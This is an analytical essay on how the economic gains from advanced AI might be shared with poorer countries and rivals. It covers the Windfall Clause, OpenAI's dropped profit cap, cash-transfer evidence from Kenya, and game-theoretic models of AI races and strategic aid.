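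The chip maker NVIDIA, by contrast, had net income of $226 billion over the four quarters that ended in October: $65.3 billion in the last quarter, $59.7 billion in the one before, and $58.3 billion and $43.0 billion in the two earlier ones. It would owe 1 percent of the $100 billion above the threshold, or about $1 billion. That is less than 4 percent of what it returned to shareholders in the last quarter.

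| Annual profit, with world output at $126 trillion | Owed under the clause | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (Anthropic, if all revenue were profit) | Nothing | 0% |
| $226 billion (NVIDIA) | $1 billion | 0.4% |
| $1.26 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| $5 trillion | $759 billion | 15% |
| $20 trillion | $5.98 trillion | 30% |

A billion dollars is about 0.3% of the $318 billion a year needed to nearly end extreme poverty. The yield is deliberately low because the clause is meant for a world that AI has already transformed, but until then it offers poor people almost nothing.

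The brackets are based only on the size of a firm's profits, whatever their source. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $130 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. World output that year was $118 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, so Alphabet would have owed a little too. NVIDIA's profits depend on AI, but they come largely from customers who are spending in the hope of their own windfall.

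### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had a stricter arrangement than the Windfall Clause. When it set up a company to raise money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Investors accepted these terms, which were close to a pure levy on rents, at 0 percent up to the cap and 100 percent above it.

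OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later investors to get lower caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to about 620 times in ten years.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter (OpenAI 2025) that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He also wrote that OpenAI might eventually need trillions of dollars. This is the competition problem that O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw. More competition should also reduce rents, so a cap at 100 times would matter less to investors, but an investor hoping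 for a 1,000-fold return would still prefer a company without a cap.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares instead. In October 2025 its stake was roughly a quarter of the company, worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The Foundation gains from this change if OpenAI does moderately well, because shares are worth something even if no investor reaches a cap. If OpenAI becomes so profitable that most investors would have reached their caps, the Foundation will get about a quarter of the further gains, when the old arrangement would have given it nearly all of them.

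The OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Its first commitment, of $25 billion, is for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. Poor countries may benefit from both, though neither is specifically for them.

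### Okun's leaky bucket

Some of the money raised never reaches the recipients. In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), the American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. The leaks include administrative costs and the work and investment that people give up because of taxes. Okun asked readers how much leakage they would accept before stopping the transfer. His answer was 60 percent for a transfer from the richest twentieth of American families to the poorest fifth.

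International transfers can be worthwhile even with much larger leaks, because the income gaps are so wide. Suppose the giver has $500,000 a year and the recipient $10,000. With log utility, where η is 1, a dollar is worth 50 times as much to the recipient, so a small transfer raises total well-being if more than one fiftieth of it arrives. The share that must arrive is only slightly higher for large transfers. It is a fortieth if the giver hands over $100,000, and a twenty-fifth if the giver hands over half their income. At an η of 1.5, a small transfer would be worthwhile even if only one dollar in 354 arrived.

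This is a very low bar, and a programme that barely clears it may still be a terrible use of money. If one charity delivers 85 percent of its funds and another 5 percent, both raise total well-being, but nobody should give to the second. The test also ignores the harm that lost money can do, for example by paying for a corrupt official's militia.

The loss that should most worry supporters of sharing may be reduced innovation, which is separate from any money lost in the transfer itself. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2 percent of the value they create. Suppose a levy takes $10 billion from a company with $100 billion in profits, and the company innovates 1 percent less because of it. If those profits are 2.2 percent of the value its innovations create, the total value is about $4.5 trillion. Losing 1 percent of that would forgo about $45 billion, over four times what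 the levy raised.

If the people who miss out earn $500,000 and the money goes to people earning $10,000, the levy still does far more good than harm at η = 1. But if more than about a fifth of the lost value would have gone to people as poor as the recipients, for example through better crop advice, the levy does more harm than good. This risk is the best reason to levy rents rather than ordinary returns. The risk matters less for a near-monopoly, which keeps much more than 2.2 percent of the value it creates.

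### Aid, governments and exports

Some economists think that money from abroad can harm a poor country even when it arrives safely. Angus Deaton argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that a government which depends on its citizens' taxes has to provide services in return, such as schools and courts, and that foreign money lets it neglect its citizens. Deaton thinks that bad government is the main reason poor countries stay poor, so large payments to their governments may prolong poverty. He accepts that some aid has worked, particularly health campaigns that have saved millions of lives.

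William Easterly is more concerned with the donors. In *The White Man's Burden* (2006), he complains that the West spent $2.3 trillion on aid over fifty years without getting twelve-cent malaria medicines to all the children who needed them. An aid agency that funds the wrong project loses nothing, because the people it serves don't pay for it and can't vote it out. An AI company that distributed its windfall abroad would have the same problem.

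Large inflows can also damage exports, which economists call Dutch disease. When donors send dollars and people exchange them for local currency to spend at home, the local currency and wages both rise. A shirt factory still sells its shirts for dollars, but those dollars now cover less of its wage bill. Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian found in *Aid, Dutch Disease, and Manufacturing Growth* (2011) that export industries grew more slowly, relative to other industries, in countries that received more aid. This would be bad for a country like Bangladesh, where sharing might be meant to make up for export jobs lost to robots. Spending the dollars on imports, such as solar panels and medicines, avoids most of the problem because nobody has to exchange them for local currency.

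### Cash in Kenyan villages

Giving cash directly to households avoids corrupt ministries and lets people decide what they need. GiveDirectly has done this in Kenya since about 2011, and economists have tested the results with some of the best experiments in aid research.

Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016) studied an early programme in 120 villages. They randomly chose half the villages, then half the eligible poor households in those villages. About 500 households received either $404 or $1,525, adjusted for local prices. Nine months after the payments began, recipients were consuming about $193 a month, compared with $158 in households without transfers. Recipients also reported greater psychological well-being, and they did not spend more on alcohol or tobacco.

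In a later experiment, Dennis Egger, Haushofer and three colleagues (2022) tested what happens when much more money arrives. GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households in an area with 653 villages. The researchers randomly chose which villages received money and which clusters of villages had many recipients or few, so they could measure effects on the neighbours. At its peak the programme added over 15 percent to the local economy. A year and a half later, recipients were consuming over a tenth more than they would have otherwise. So were households that had received nothing, because recipients spent the money at local businesses. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent. Each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50, so in this case there was a net gain instead of leakage.

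Michael Walker and colleagues returned to the same area and recorded more than 100,000 births. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), they report that infant deaths in recipient households fell by almost half. The effect was largest for mothers who received the money around the time they gave birth and lived near a clinic with a doctor, and it faded after the payments ended.

These trials are good evidence about what poor people do with money, but weaker evidence about much larger transfers. If $318 billion a year went to the 811 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $390. In a country with a national income of $800 per head where half the population qualified, the payments would equal almost a quarter of national income, every year and in every region at once.

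The Kenyan villages were part of a much larger economy. When demand rose, traders could bring in goods from the rest of Kenya at much the same prices, and the villages could not push up the Kenyan shilling. A whole country would have to import the extra goods or produce them itself, so it could suffer Dutch disease, which no village experiment can detect. The trials provide little evidence about Deaton's worry, since no government came to depend on the money. Most of them also involved payments that people knew would end.

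In another GiveDirectly experiment, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared 100 villages that got nothing with 195 that received one of three transfers: a single payment, about 75 cents a day per adult for two years, or the same daily amount for twelve years. In results published in 2023, people who received money did not work less overall, although many moved from wage work into their own businesses. Twelve years of payments is closer to a permanent AI dividend than anything tested before, but 75 cents a day is only about $270 a year, far less than the $40,000 a year that Bostrom and colleagues imagine.

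A sensible donor would therefore expand payments in steps and track prices, exchange rates and exports nationwide. Nothing in the trials suggests that the first steps would fail, and even $100 billion a year would be small next to a $5 trillion windfall.

### Paying now or later

An AI company could accept all of this and still ask to wait. If it invests the money first, it will have more to give later, and the poor might end up with more. Bill Gates, for example, made his fortune before he gave much of it away.

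Invested money grows during the wait, but each dollar may do less good by the time it arrives. If recipients' incomes grow by g percent a year, the value of a dollar to them falls by about ηg percent a year. There is also a chance of p percent a year that the money never comes. Waiting is therefore better only if the investment returns more than about ηg + p percent a year. The table applies this to $100 that a company pays out after twenty years, with η set to 1.

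| Yearly return | Growth of recipients' incomes | Worth of the later payment if it is certain | Worth with a 5% yearly chance of a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | $100 | $36 |
| 8% | 3% | $258 | $93 |
| 8% | 0% | $466 | $167 |
| 20% | 3% | $2,123 | $761 |

The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when AI investments return far more than ordinary ones and the poor see no growth of their own. The second condition is plausible for some countries. *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, with 32 countries accounting for 95 percent of that growth. This concentration partly reflects the size of economies, since even rapid growth in Malawi would barely change the world total. But where incomes really are stagnating, waiting means leaving people in severe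 poverty for another twenty years.

The table also leaves out the returns recipients could earn on the money. A family that buys a cow or keeps a daughter in school is investing too, and the large local effects in Kenya suggest that such investments can earn very high returns.

A later payment also cannot help someone who has died. Nearly five million children a year die before the age of five, most of them from causes that money can prevent. A supporter of waiting can answer that AI may save lives too, so taking money from it would also lead to some deaths. Suppose the biggest American AI companies gave away 1 percent of their current infrastructure spending, about $7.5 billion a year, for ten years, and that this delayed a cure for malaria by 1 percent of ten years, or about five weeks. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so about 60,000 people would die because of the delay. Charity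 evaluators estimate that the best malaria programmes save a life for around $5,000. Even if spending on this scale were only a tenth as effective, the $75 billion would save 1.5 million people.

The answer changes if AI would soon cure almost everything. About 60 million people die each year, so a five-week delay in ending nearly all deaths would mean about six million more deaths, four times the number of lives the donations would save on the cautious estimate. This is a real argument for investing first, but only for someone who is confident both that such an AI is coming and that a little more money would bring it noticeably sooner. The second belief is doubtful because companies already spend so much that another 1 percent probably speeds up progress by less than 1 percent.

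The chance of a broken promise matters as much as the rate of return. At a return of 8 percent and income growth of 3 percent, a yearly risk of just under 5 percent that the promise will be broken cancels the advantage of waiting. At a return of 20 percent, the risk would have to be about 14 percent. OpenAI's profit cap lasted six years, and governments have halved some aid budgets within two years. But Sweden has met the United Nations' 0.7 percent aid target for about half a century, so promises can last if voters keep supporting them. A company may be most likely to break its promise once the promise becomes valuable, because breaking it then saves the most money and the company has the most power to do so.

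Much of this risk disappears if a company gives away shares now and leaves the money invested. Dennis and colleagues list equity in AI companies as one way of sharing the proceeds. If a trust for people in poor countries owned 5 percent of a company outright, its stake would gain value as the company grew, and the company could not take it back. The trust could sell some shares each year for urgent needs, such as vaccines, and keep the rest. It would lose heavily if AI companies failed, so it should hold other investments too. An owner who thinks the money should stay in AI for another twenty years can put it in such a trust today instead of keeping it.

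## Sharing as a bargain: how strategic motives change who gets what

A government may share AI's gains to get something in return, such as another country's agreement not to build dangerous systems. It can do this without accepting any of the moral arguments for sharing. But it will give to different people than a government acting on those arguments would, often in a different form, and it will have different reasons to stop.

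### Two rules for the same budget

An altruist who accepts the welfare argument gives each dollar where it does the most good, usually to the poorest people within reach. A strategist pays a country only if its cooperation is worth more than the least it would accept, known as its outside option. The payment is then slightly above that minimum.

The table applies both rules to four invented countries with 50 million people each. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

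| Country | Income per head | Worth of its cooperation to the giver | Its outside option | Altruist gives | Strategist gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, with no role in AI | $700 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Poor, mines a metal for chips | $1,500 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle-income, makes chip equipment | $12,000 | 40 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Rich, with its own AI companies | $45,000 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

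Both givers spend $17 billion, but no country receives money from both. The strategist gives the rich country nothing because its cooperation costs too much. The strategist pays the mining country only a fifth of what its cooperation is worth, because the country has few other buyers and its government needs cash. If a drought halved incomes there, an altruist would have a reason to send more, while a strategist might be able to pay less.

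Strategic motives also change the form that sharing takes. An altruistic donor can give cash directly to households and ask for nothing in return. A strategic donor needs an agreement, so the offer has to appeal to whoever signs it, and a ruler may prefer surveillance software to clinics. The strategic donor also wants to attach conditions and be able to stop paying if the other side breaks them.

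Poor countries without leverage can still receive help that protects the giver directly. Dennis and colleagues mention AI systems that detect dangerous pathogens in public health data. A rich country gains if a poor one spots an epidemic early, even if the poor one promises nothing in return, so it has a reason to provide these systems even where people might have preferred clean water.

Countries can also get a better price by bargaining together. If a giver needs six votes out of ten for a rule worth 30 to it, and each country would lose 0.5 by agreeing, it can buy the six votes for about 3, because each country knows that another could take its place. Together, the ten countries could ask for anything up to 30. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, want research on regional alliances of this kind. They also suggest that India might demand better terms for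 other countries too, since it is OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google. But India would have to want to help them, and a giver with strategic motives would rather pay India alone.

### The price of a rival's restraint

The rule is harder to apply when the recipient is a competitor. Imagine two countries racing to build transformative AI, where winning is worth 1,000 in some unit. The country that is behind has a 20 percent chance of winning, which is worth 200, and staying in the race costs it 50, so it expects to gain 150 by continuing. If it fully trusts the leader, a promise of more than 150 will persuade it to drop out. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will pay, the promise has to be more than 300.

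The deal fails at that price. If the rival drops out, the leader's chance of winning rises from 80 to 100 percent. That increase is worth 200 to the leader, so it would pay 150 but not 300. Being honest doesn't help the leader, because if it intends to pay, it must count the full 300 as a cost.

Shared danger makes a deal easier to reach. If the race adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 4,000, then racing lowers each side's expected payoff by another 80. The rival's outside option falls to 70, and the leader's gain from a deal rises to 280. Even a rival that sees only a 50 percent chance of the leader keeping its word would now accept a promise of 140, which is well below the leader's gain.

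Fear of the winner makes a bargain harder to reach. Setting the disaster aside, suppose that losing does 500 worth of harm to the rival because the winner could then threaten it. Dropping out raises the chance of that harm from 80 percent to 100 percent, so the rival asks for 250. If it believed a guarantee of its security, it would ask for only 150 again. Strategic offers therefore often include things that an altruist would never think of sending, such as missile defences.

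### Justen's case for strategic sharing

Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, supports altruistic sharing but also wants governments to think of sharing as a trade. The essay describes two things the United States might get in return.

Sharing the gains from AI could encourage countries to join a coalition for safe AI. Members would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities, and their share of the gains would make up for the burden of these rules. O'Keefe has sketched such a coalition, called "Chips for Peace".

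The United States could instead offer benefits to secure its own lead, so that an American project had time for safety tests without a competitor close behind. Competitors might get defensive AI systems if they gave up the riskiest development and did not steal model weights. Allies in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, might get money and military protection in return for reliable supplies and stricter export controls.

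Securing a lead is the more doubtful aim, because it makes the world safer only if the leader uses the extra time well. Justen admits that an American project might instead advance faster than its own safety work. A competitor can't easily tell in advance which will happen, so it may not want to give up its own AI programme.

Large concessions may require sharing power as well as benefits. If China stopped its most advanced AI work in return for access to American models, the United States could later cut off that access and leave China with neither. Justen thinks that in a tense period China might even attack American data centres to avoid that position. If China had a copy of the model or a veto over its use, these would be harder to take back, but the United States would give up some of the advantage it wanted to protect.

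Less drastic offers leave the giver in control. The United States could share models one to three generations old, narrow systems for medicine, or a monitored connection that it could slow down or switch off. These controls protect the giver, but they make the offer worth less to a recipient who doubts the giver's intentions. A recipient who has already received cash doesn't need to trust the giver, but could keep the money and return to the race, so the giver bears the risk.

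Justen lists several ways to make promises more believable, including inspections, ratified treaties, a record of keeping smaller promises, and small steps that either side can reverse. For example, China might pause a programme without dismantling it. Holding money with a neutral third party could also make the failed deal above work. Suppose the leader deposits 120, which the third party pays out while the rival stays out of the race, and promises another 60. A rival that trusts the third party fully but counts the leader's promise at half its value would value this offer at 150. The leader pays 180, which is less than the 200 it gains.

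Payments for restraint also reward countries for becoming a threat. If the rival in the example can spend 30 to raise its chance of winning from 20 to 30 percent, its outside option rises by 100. The spending is worthwhile even if the rival never intends to finish the race. Justen names this risk, along with resentment among countries that get nothing, and calls for careful design. But any scheme that pays countries according to how dangerous they are will have this problem to some degree. Paying all countries on the same terms for joining a coalition would reduce it, but many would be paid more than they needed to join.

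### When the leader no longer needs to keep its word

Inspections and treaties work only while the leading country has something to lose by cheating. Justen worries about AI so powerful that its owner could ignore sanctions and even survive a nuclear strike. Other governments might refuse a deal today because they expect the United States to acquire such AI, even if they are wrong.

Suppose a leader offers its rival 30 a year for ten years, and the rival needs 150 to accept. If both expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage after three years, the rival can count on only 90 of the promised 300. Adding years to the offer doesn't help. The leader would have to pay more in the first three years, or hand over something that remains useful afterwards.

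Governments might also use their AI systems to bind themselves to treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, by legal scholars, proposes that states build AI agents that carry out orders unless the orders would breach a chosen treaty.

A government whose officials, hackers and soldiers were mostly such agents would find it hard to break its word. But other governments would still have to check that the agents worked this way and that there were no secret ones without the restriction, which may be no easier than checking the original promise.

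### How sharing changes a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

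If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that value exceeds 1. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If two teams know both capabilities, the chance is 67 percent rather than 50, because a leader with a competitor close behind takes more risks.

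Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to lower enmity, including sharing technology or merging projects. Sharing the prize would also lower it in their model. If the winner gives the loser a third, losing becomes worth half as much as winning, and enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5. This cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero when two teams know neither team's capability, but only from 67 to 42 percent when they know both. Trust also matters. If the teams know neither capability, and each intends to share but thinks the other is only 50 percent likely to do so, the chance of disaster is still 33 percent.

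*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which giving the loser a large enough share removes the incentive to deploy first. These results are about sharing money or other winnings. Sharing the technology itself is more complicated because it also changes who can win.

In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two countries that learn about a dangerous technology over time and choose when to use it. A more powerful version gives a country a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. The country that is behind waits if enmity is moderate, or if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners on safety. Helping it catch up then gives it a reason to compete, which raises the risk to both countries. But if the country behind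 is a bitter rival with a fair chance of winning, it may gamble on a technology it barely understands. Helping it catch up in that case makes everyone safer, because it can compete just as well while taking more care.

A government that shares technology only with rivals it partly trusts may therefore be helping the wrong ones, though few voters would want to help rivals it distrusts. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide which side to help. They think reducing enmity may be better, and in their model doing so never raises the risk.

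Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both countries use their most powerful version of the technology if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, both hold back while one is behind the other. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both countries would stop holding back. A much bigger improvement could still help, and so could a small one if the countries were enemies who would use the technology anyway.

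### Why a leader might pay in technology

In *The IAEA Solution*, another draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe one advantage that sharing technology has over paying cash. In their model, a leader pays a country behind it to stay out of the race. If the leader pays in yearly instalments, its lead grows while the other country does no research. Eventually that country is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader stops paying. The other country would foresee this and return to the race shortly before that point. The leader would expect this and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the two countries never make a deal.

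The leader could instead pass on one older discovery for every new one it makes. The gap then stays the same, so the country behind can always resume the race if the leader cheats. Both benefit because only one of them does risky research, and the country behind also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. Cash can still work if discoveries come slowly, because the payments then last a long time before the lead becomes too large, and in some versions of the model only cash works.

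The gap also determines who gets an offer. In one example, a country one discovery behind would rather race, while a country two discoveries behind accepts the deal. If the gap is three or more, the leader won't share. In other versions, a country far behind still gets an offer because its research could cause accidents that harm the leader. The leader has no reason in any version to share with a country that would never do the research, and most poor countries are in that position.

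The threat of resuming the race keeps the deal in place, but it also makes a collapse dangerous. If the deal breaks down after ten years, the two sides resume the race with the same gap between them but much more powerful technology.

Secrecy makes such deals harder, although Stafford and Trager find that some hold even if one side cannot see what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a company's progress only after a delay, because companies often have unreleased systems. A country owed a share of discoveries would similarly struggle to know whether it was getting all of it.

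### Insurance once the favourites are known

Countries that don't know who will win have a reason to agree on sharing beforehand. In the earlier insurance example, two countries that each had an equal chance of $100,000 or $25,000 per person both preferred a guaranteed $62,500. Bostrom and colleagues apply this insurance argument to power as well. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

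That argument dates from a time when the winner was harder to predict. The United States is now ahead of China, and both are well ahead of everyone else. The table shows how the example changes as one country becomes more likely to win, with η at 1 and equal populations.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other country would accept | Gain left to divide |
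|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 80% | $75,800 | $33,000 | $16,200 |
| 99% | $98,600 | $25,300 | $1,100 |

A country with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse an equal split, but both countries would gain if it took $84,000 and left the other $41,000. The argument for sharing therefore still holds when the odds are unequal, though on unequal terms. It nearly disappears when one country is almost certain to win.

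The countries also have to agree on the odds. If each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, they will together demand about $151,600 when there is only $125,000 to divide. Governments that care more about power than income may have little interest in insurance, since it appeals only to those who value the second half of the prize less than the first.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes early deals of this kind, in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources before either knows which would dominate. Such a deal would need strong enforcement, because the winner would no longer need the insurance. The argument is strongest for these two countries, since each could still lose, and it gives almost no support for sharing with countries like Kenya.

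### Sharing through ownership

Kenya could still protect itself by owning part of the companies that might win. In 2025, Bostrom proposed a system based on this idea, called open global investment. AI companies would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

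Shareholders would receive profits and votes. A company could reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, which would also give countries a reason to accept those rules. The plan relies on existing property law, and a government that broke its promise would anger its own investors as well as foreign ones. Companies could also build data centres in several countries, so that if one government broke its promise, the others could seize the data centres on their territory.

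Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would spread the gains more widely than a nationalised American project, since Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates about 0.96 for the nationalised project, even if all Americans had equal stakes, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, so both distributions would be extremely unequal. People living on $2 a day don't buy shares, and anyone who pays full price for a share is making an investment rather than receiving a gift. To help the poor, the plan depends on governments or charities buying shares for them.

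It would also do little to keep a rival out of the race. Suppose the rival with a 20 percent chance of winning owns 12 percent of the leader's project and can never lose its stake. If it drops out, its shares bring it 120. If it races, it can expect the 150 from before plus 96 from the shares, because the leader now wins only 80 percent of the time. Racing leaves it 126 better off. If racing carried no risk of disaster, the rival would have to own three-quarters of the leader's project before the shares alone kept it out.

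Bostrom concedes that the profits and votes rivals could get under his plan would not currently be enough to make them abandon their own projects, but he thinks those projects might become somewhat smaller or less urgent. He says shares in the leader might be enough to persuade rivals to stop if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing could end in catastrophe. If the leader could also make a rival forfeit its shares for racing, the rival would have a much stronger incentive not to race. But a leader with the right to confiscate shares might look for an excuse to do so, and the rival would again have to trust the leader.

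### Dependence on the giver

Wiaterek and Snoeij expect strategic sharing to concentrate power further in the United States and China and to leave other countries choosing between two suppliers. Dennis and colleagues describe terms that would have this effect, such as banning recipients from developing competing models or requiring them to use only the provider's cloud services. They also note that a country that has planned around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them.

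Under the strategist's rule, this could happen without anyone making a threat at the start. Suppose a country could run its public services on a local AI system worth 40 a year, but accepts a foreign government's offer of one worth 60 on the condition that it uses nothing else. Ten years later, the local firms have closed, the engineers have emigrated, and refusing a new deal would leave the country with only 10 a year. The foreign government can now cut the benefit to just over 10, or maintain the service and ask for a military base in return. If it cuts the benefit, the country will lose all it had gained over the local system within seven years.

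A government that expects this can ask for the right to use other suppliers, or for a local copy of the model. It will probably receive less money in exchange, because the giver gets less leverage over it. Competition between the United States and China also improves its terms, as long as it can switch between them.

Supporters of strategic sharing can reply that charity also creates dependence. When rich governments cut aid by almost a quarter in 2025, the recipients had nothing to withhold. A country that makes essential chip equipment can withhold it, and a new president who dislikes foreign aid will still want that equipment. A bargain that serves both sides can therefore survive a shift in public opinion, and perhaps a change of government.

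Sharing based on mutual interest lasts only while the giver still needs the other side, and advanced AI may shorten that time. An AI that designs new materials could make a mine worthless, and a leader far enough ahead no longer has to pay for anyone's restraint. Mutual interest is probably more durable than goodwill when large powers can harm each other for decades. For a small supplier, it may disappear faster than aid given out of goodwill, such as Sweden's. Such a country would do well to ask early for payment in things that keep their value after its leverage is gone, such as power stations, trained engineers or shares that nobody can take back.

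## What strategic giving has done in practice

Governments have long used money and technology to gain influence abroad, so there is plenty of evidence about who receives such gifts and what the givers get in return. Most of this evidence comes from foreign aid.

### Who gets aid

*Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (Alesina and Dollar, 2000) compares the aid that countries received between 1970 and 1994 with their incomes, policies, colonial histories and votes at the United Nations. Where aid went depended as much on political and strategic considerations as on poverty and good policy. A badly run, undemocratic former colony that stayed friendly with its old ruler got more than an equally poor, better-run country that had never been a colony. The Nordic countries gave more weight to poverty, while France favoured its former colonies.

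Later research has reached similar conclusions. *Aid effectiveness and donor motives* (Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg, 2024) reviews this literature and concludes that economic need plays only a minor role in how donors allocate aid. Between 1960 and 2013, the poorest fifth of countries never received much more than 5 percent of all aid in a year. One estimate it cites is that allocating aid according to poverty would lift almost twice as many people out of poverty. Most studies do find that poorer countries get more aid, but donors may not be acting out of generosity, because a poor government's cooperation is also cheaper to buy.

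Strategy is only one reason aid misses the poorest people. The World Bank and the African Development Bank also favour richer regions within African countries. World Bank staff said in a survey that aid works better in poor or remote areas, but they tend to avoid them because projects there are harder to carry out. A well-meaning donor of AI tools could easily do the same, since a tutoring app, for example, is simpler to launch in a capital city.

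### The price of a vote

The United Nations Security Council provides an unusually good test of strategic giving because ten of its 15 seats rotate among countries that serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid each developing country received while it held a seat with the aid it received at other times between 1946 and 2001. A seat raised American aid by 59 percent on average, or about $16 million a year for a typical country.

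A Security Council seat might also bring a country more aid by drawing attention to its needs or making its diplomats more skilful. To test these explanations, Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members got essentially no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest articles, but nearly 170 percent more, or about $45 million, in the third with the most. Countries campaign for seats years in advance, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a war. Their aid also rose in the year they were elected and fell back soon after they left the Council.

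The effect on aid from United Nations agencies was smaller. The average increase of 8 percent could be due to chance, but in the council's busiest years it was 53 percent. UNICEF, the children's agency, seems to account for much of this, and every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. So even aid for children depended on the council's agenda, although a busy year for the council doesn't increase the needs of children in member countries.

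Kuziemko and Werker could not test whether the money changed any votes, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without it and governments rarely call votes they expect to lose. Dreher and colleagues do find consistent evidence that donors can influence votes in several international bodies. In one study, American aid and loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund rose for temporary members of the Security Council that voted with the United States every time, but not for those that defected even once. Such payments may reward votes that countries would have cast anyway, and researchers have found it very hard to distinguish this from buying votes.

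Donors also get commercial benefits. One study of German aid from 1962 to 2005 estimated that each dollar brought up to $1.50 in German exports, and a later study estimated 83 cents. Aid from other European countries reduced those exports, so donors were partly competing for the same customers. A survey by Heidland and other economists also finds substantial benefits to donors, though these depend heavily on the type of aid and the recipient country.

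Goodwill is harder to buy. American spending on HIV/AIDS seems to have improved opinions of the United States considerably, perhaps because the benefits were so obvious. Studies disagree about whether Chinese projects make people more or less favourable to China. A government that hopes to win goodwill with AI subscriptions should therefore probably start with something whose benefits patients or parents will notice.

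### Whether politically motivated aid helps growth

Aid given to buy a country's vote can still pay for a good road, so politically motivated aid could help the people who receive it. The evidence on whether it does is less consistent than the evidence on votes. Even for aid as a whole, most of the careful studies that Dreher and colleagues review find either a small positive effect on growth or no reliable effect.

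Bearce and Tirone (2010) argue in *Foreign Aid Effectiveness and the Strategic Goals of Donor Governments* that aid promotes growth by encouraging economic reform, but only if the donor has little to gain strategically. A donor that badly needs a military base will keep paying even when the host breaks a promise to reform. The host knows this, so it doesn't reform. Competition between donors has a similar effect. In an account of Cold War aid, Devpolicy's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024) explains that strict conditions can push recipients towards a rival donor.

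Smith and Bueno de Mesquita report in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* that the economies of countries elected to the council shrink by 3.5 percent relative to others over the two-year term and the two years after it. Political aid may not be the cause. In an economy of $5 billion, an extra $16 million a year in aid is about 0.3 percent of output, and it is hard to see how so little money could cause a loss ten times as large.

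Evidence on individual projects is more reassuring. *The Costs of Favoritism* (2010), a working paper on the World Bank's ratings of its finished projects, found that projects in countries with a temporary Security Council seat or a seat on the Bank's board were on average no more likely to get a bad rating. In the published version, Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2013) found harm among Security Council members only if the country already had too much short-term debt or was spending too much on servicing its debts. Political favour may lead lenders to overlook a weak economy, but it doesn't seem to harm projects in countries with sound economies.

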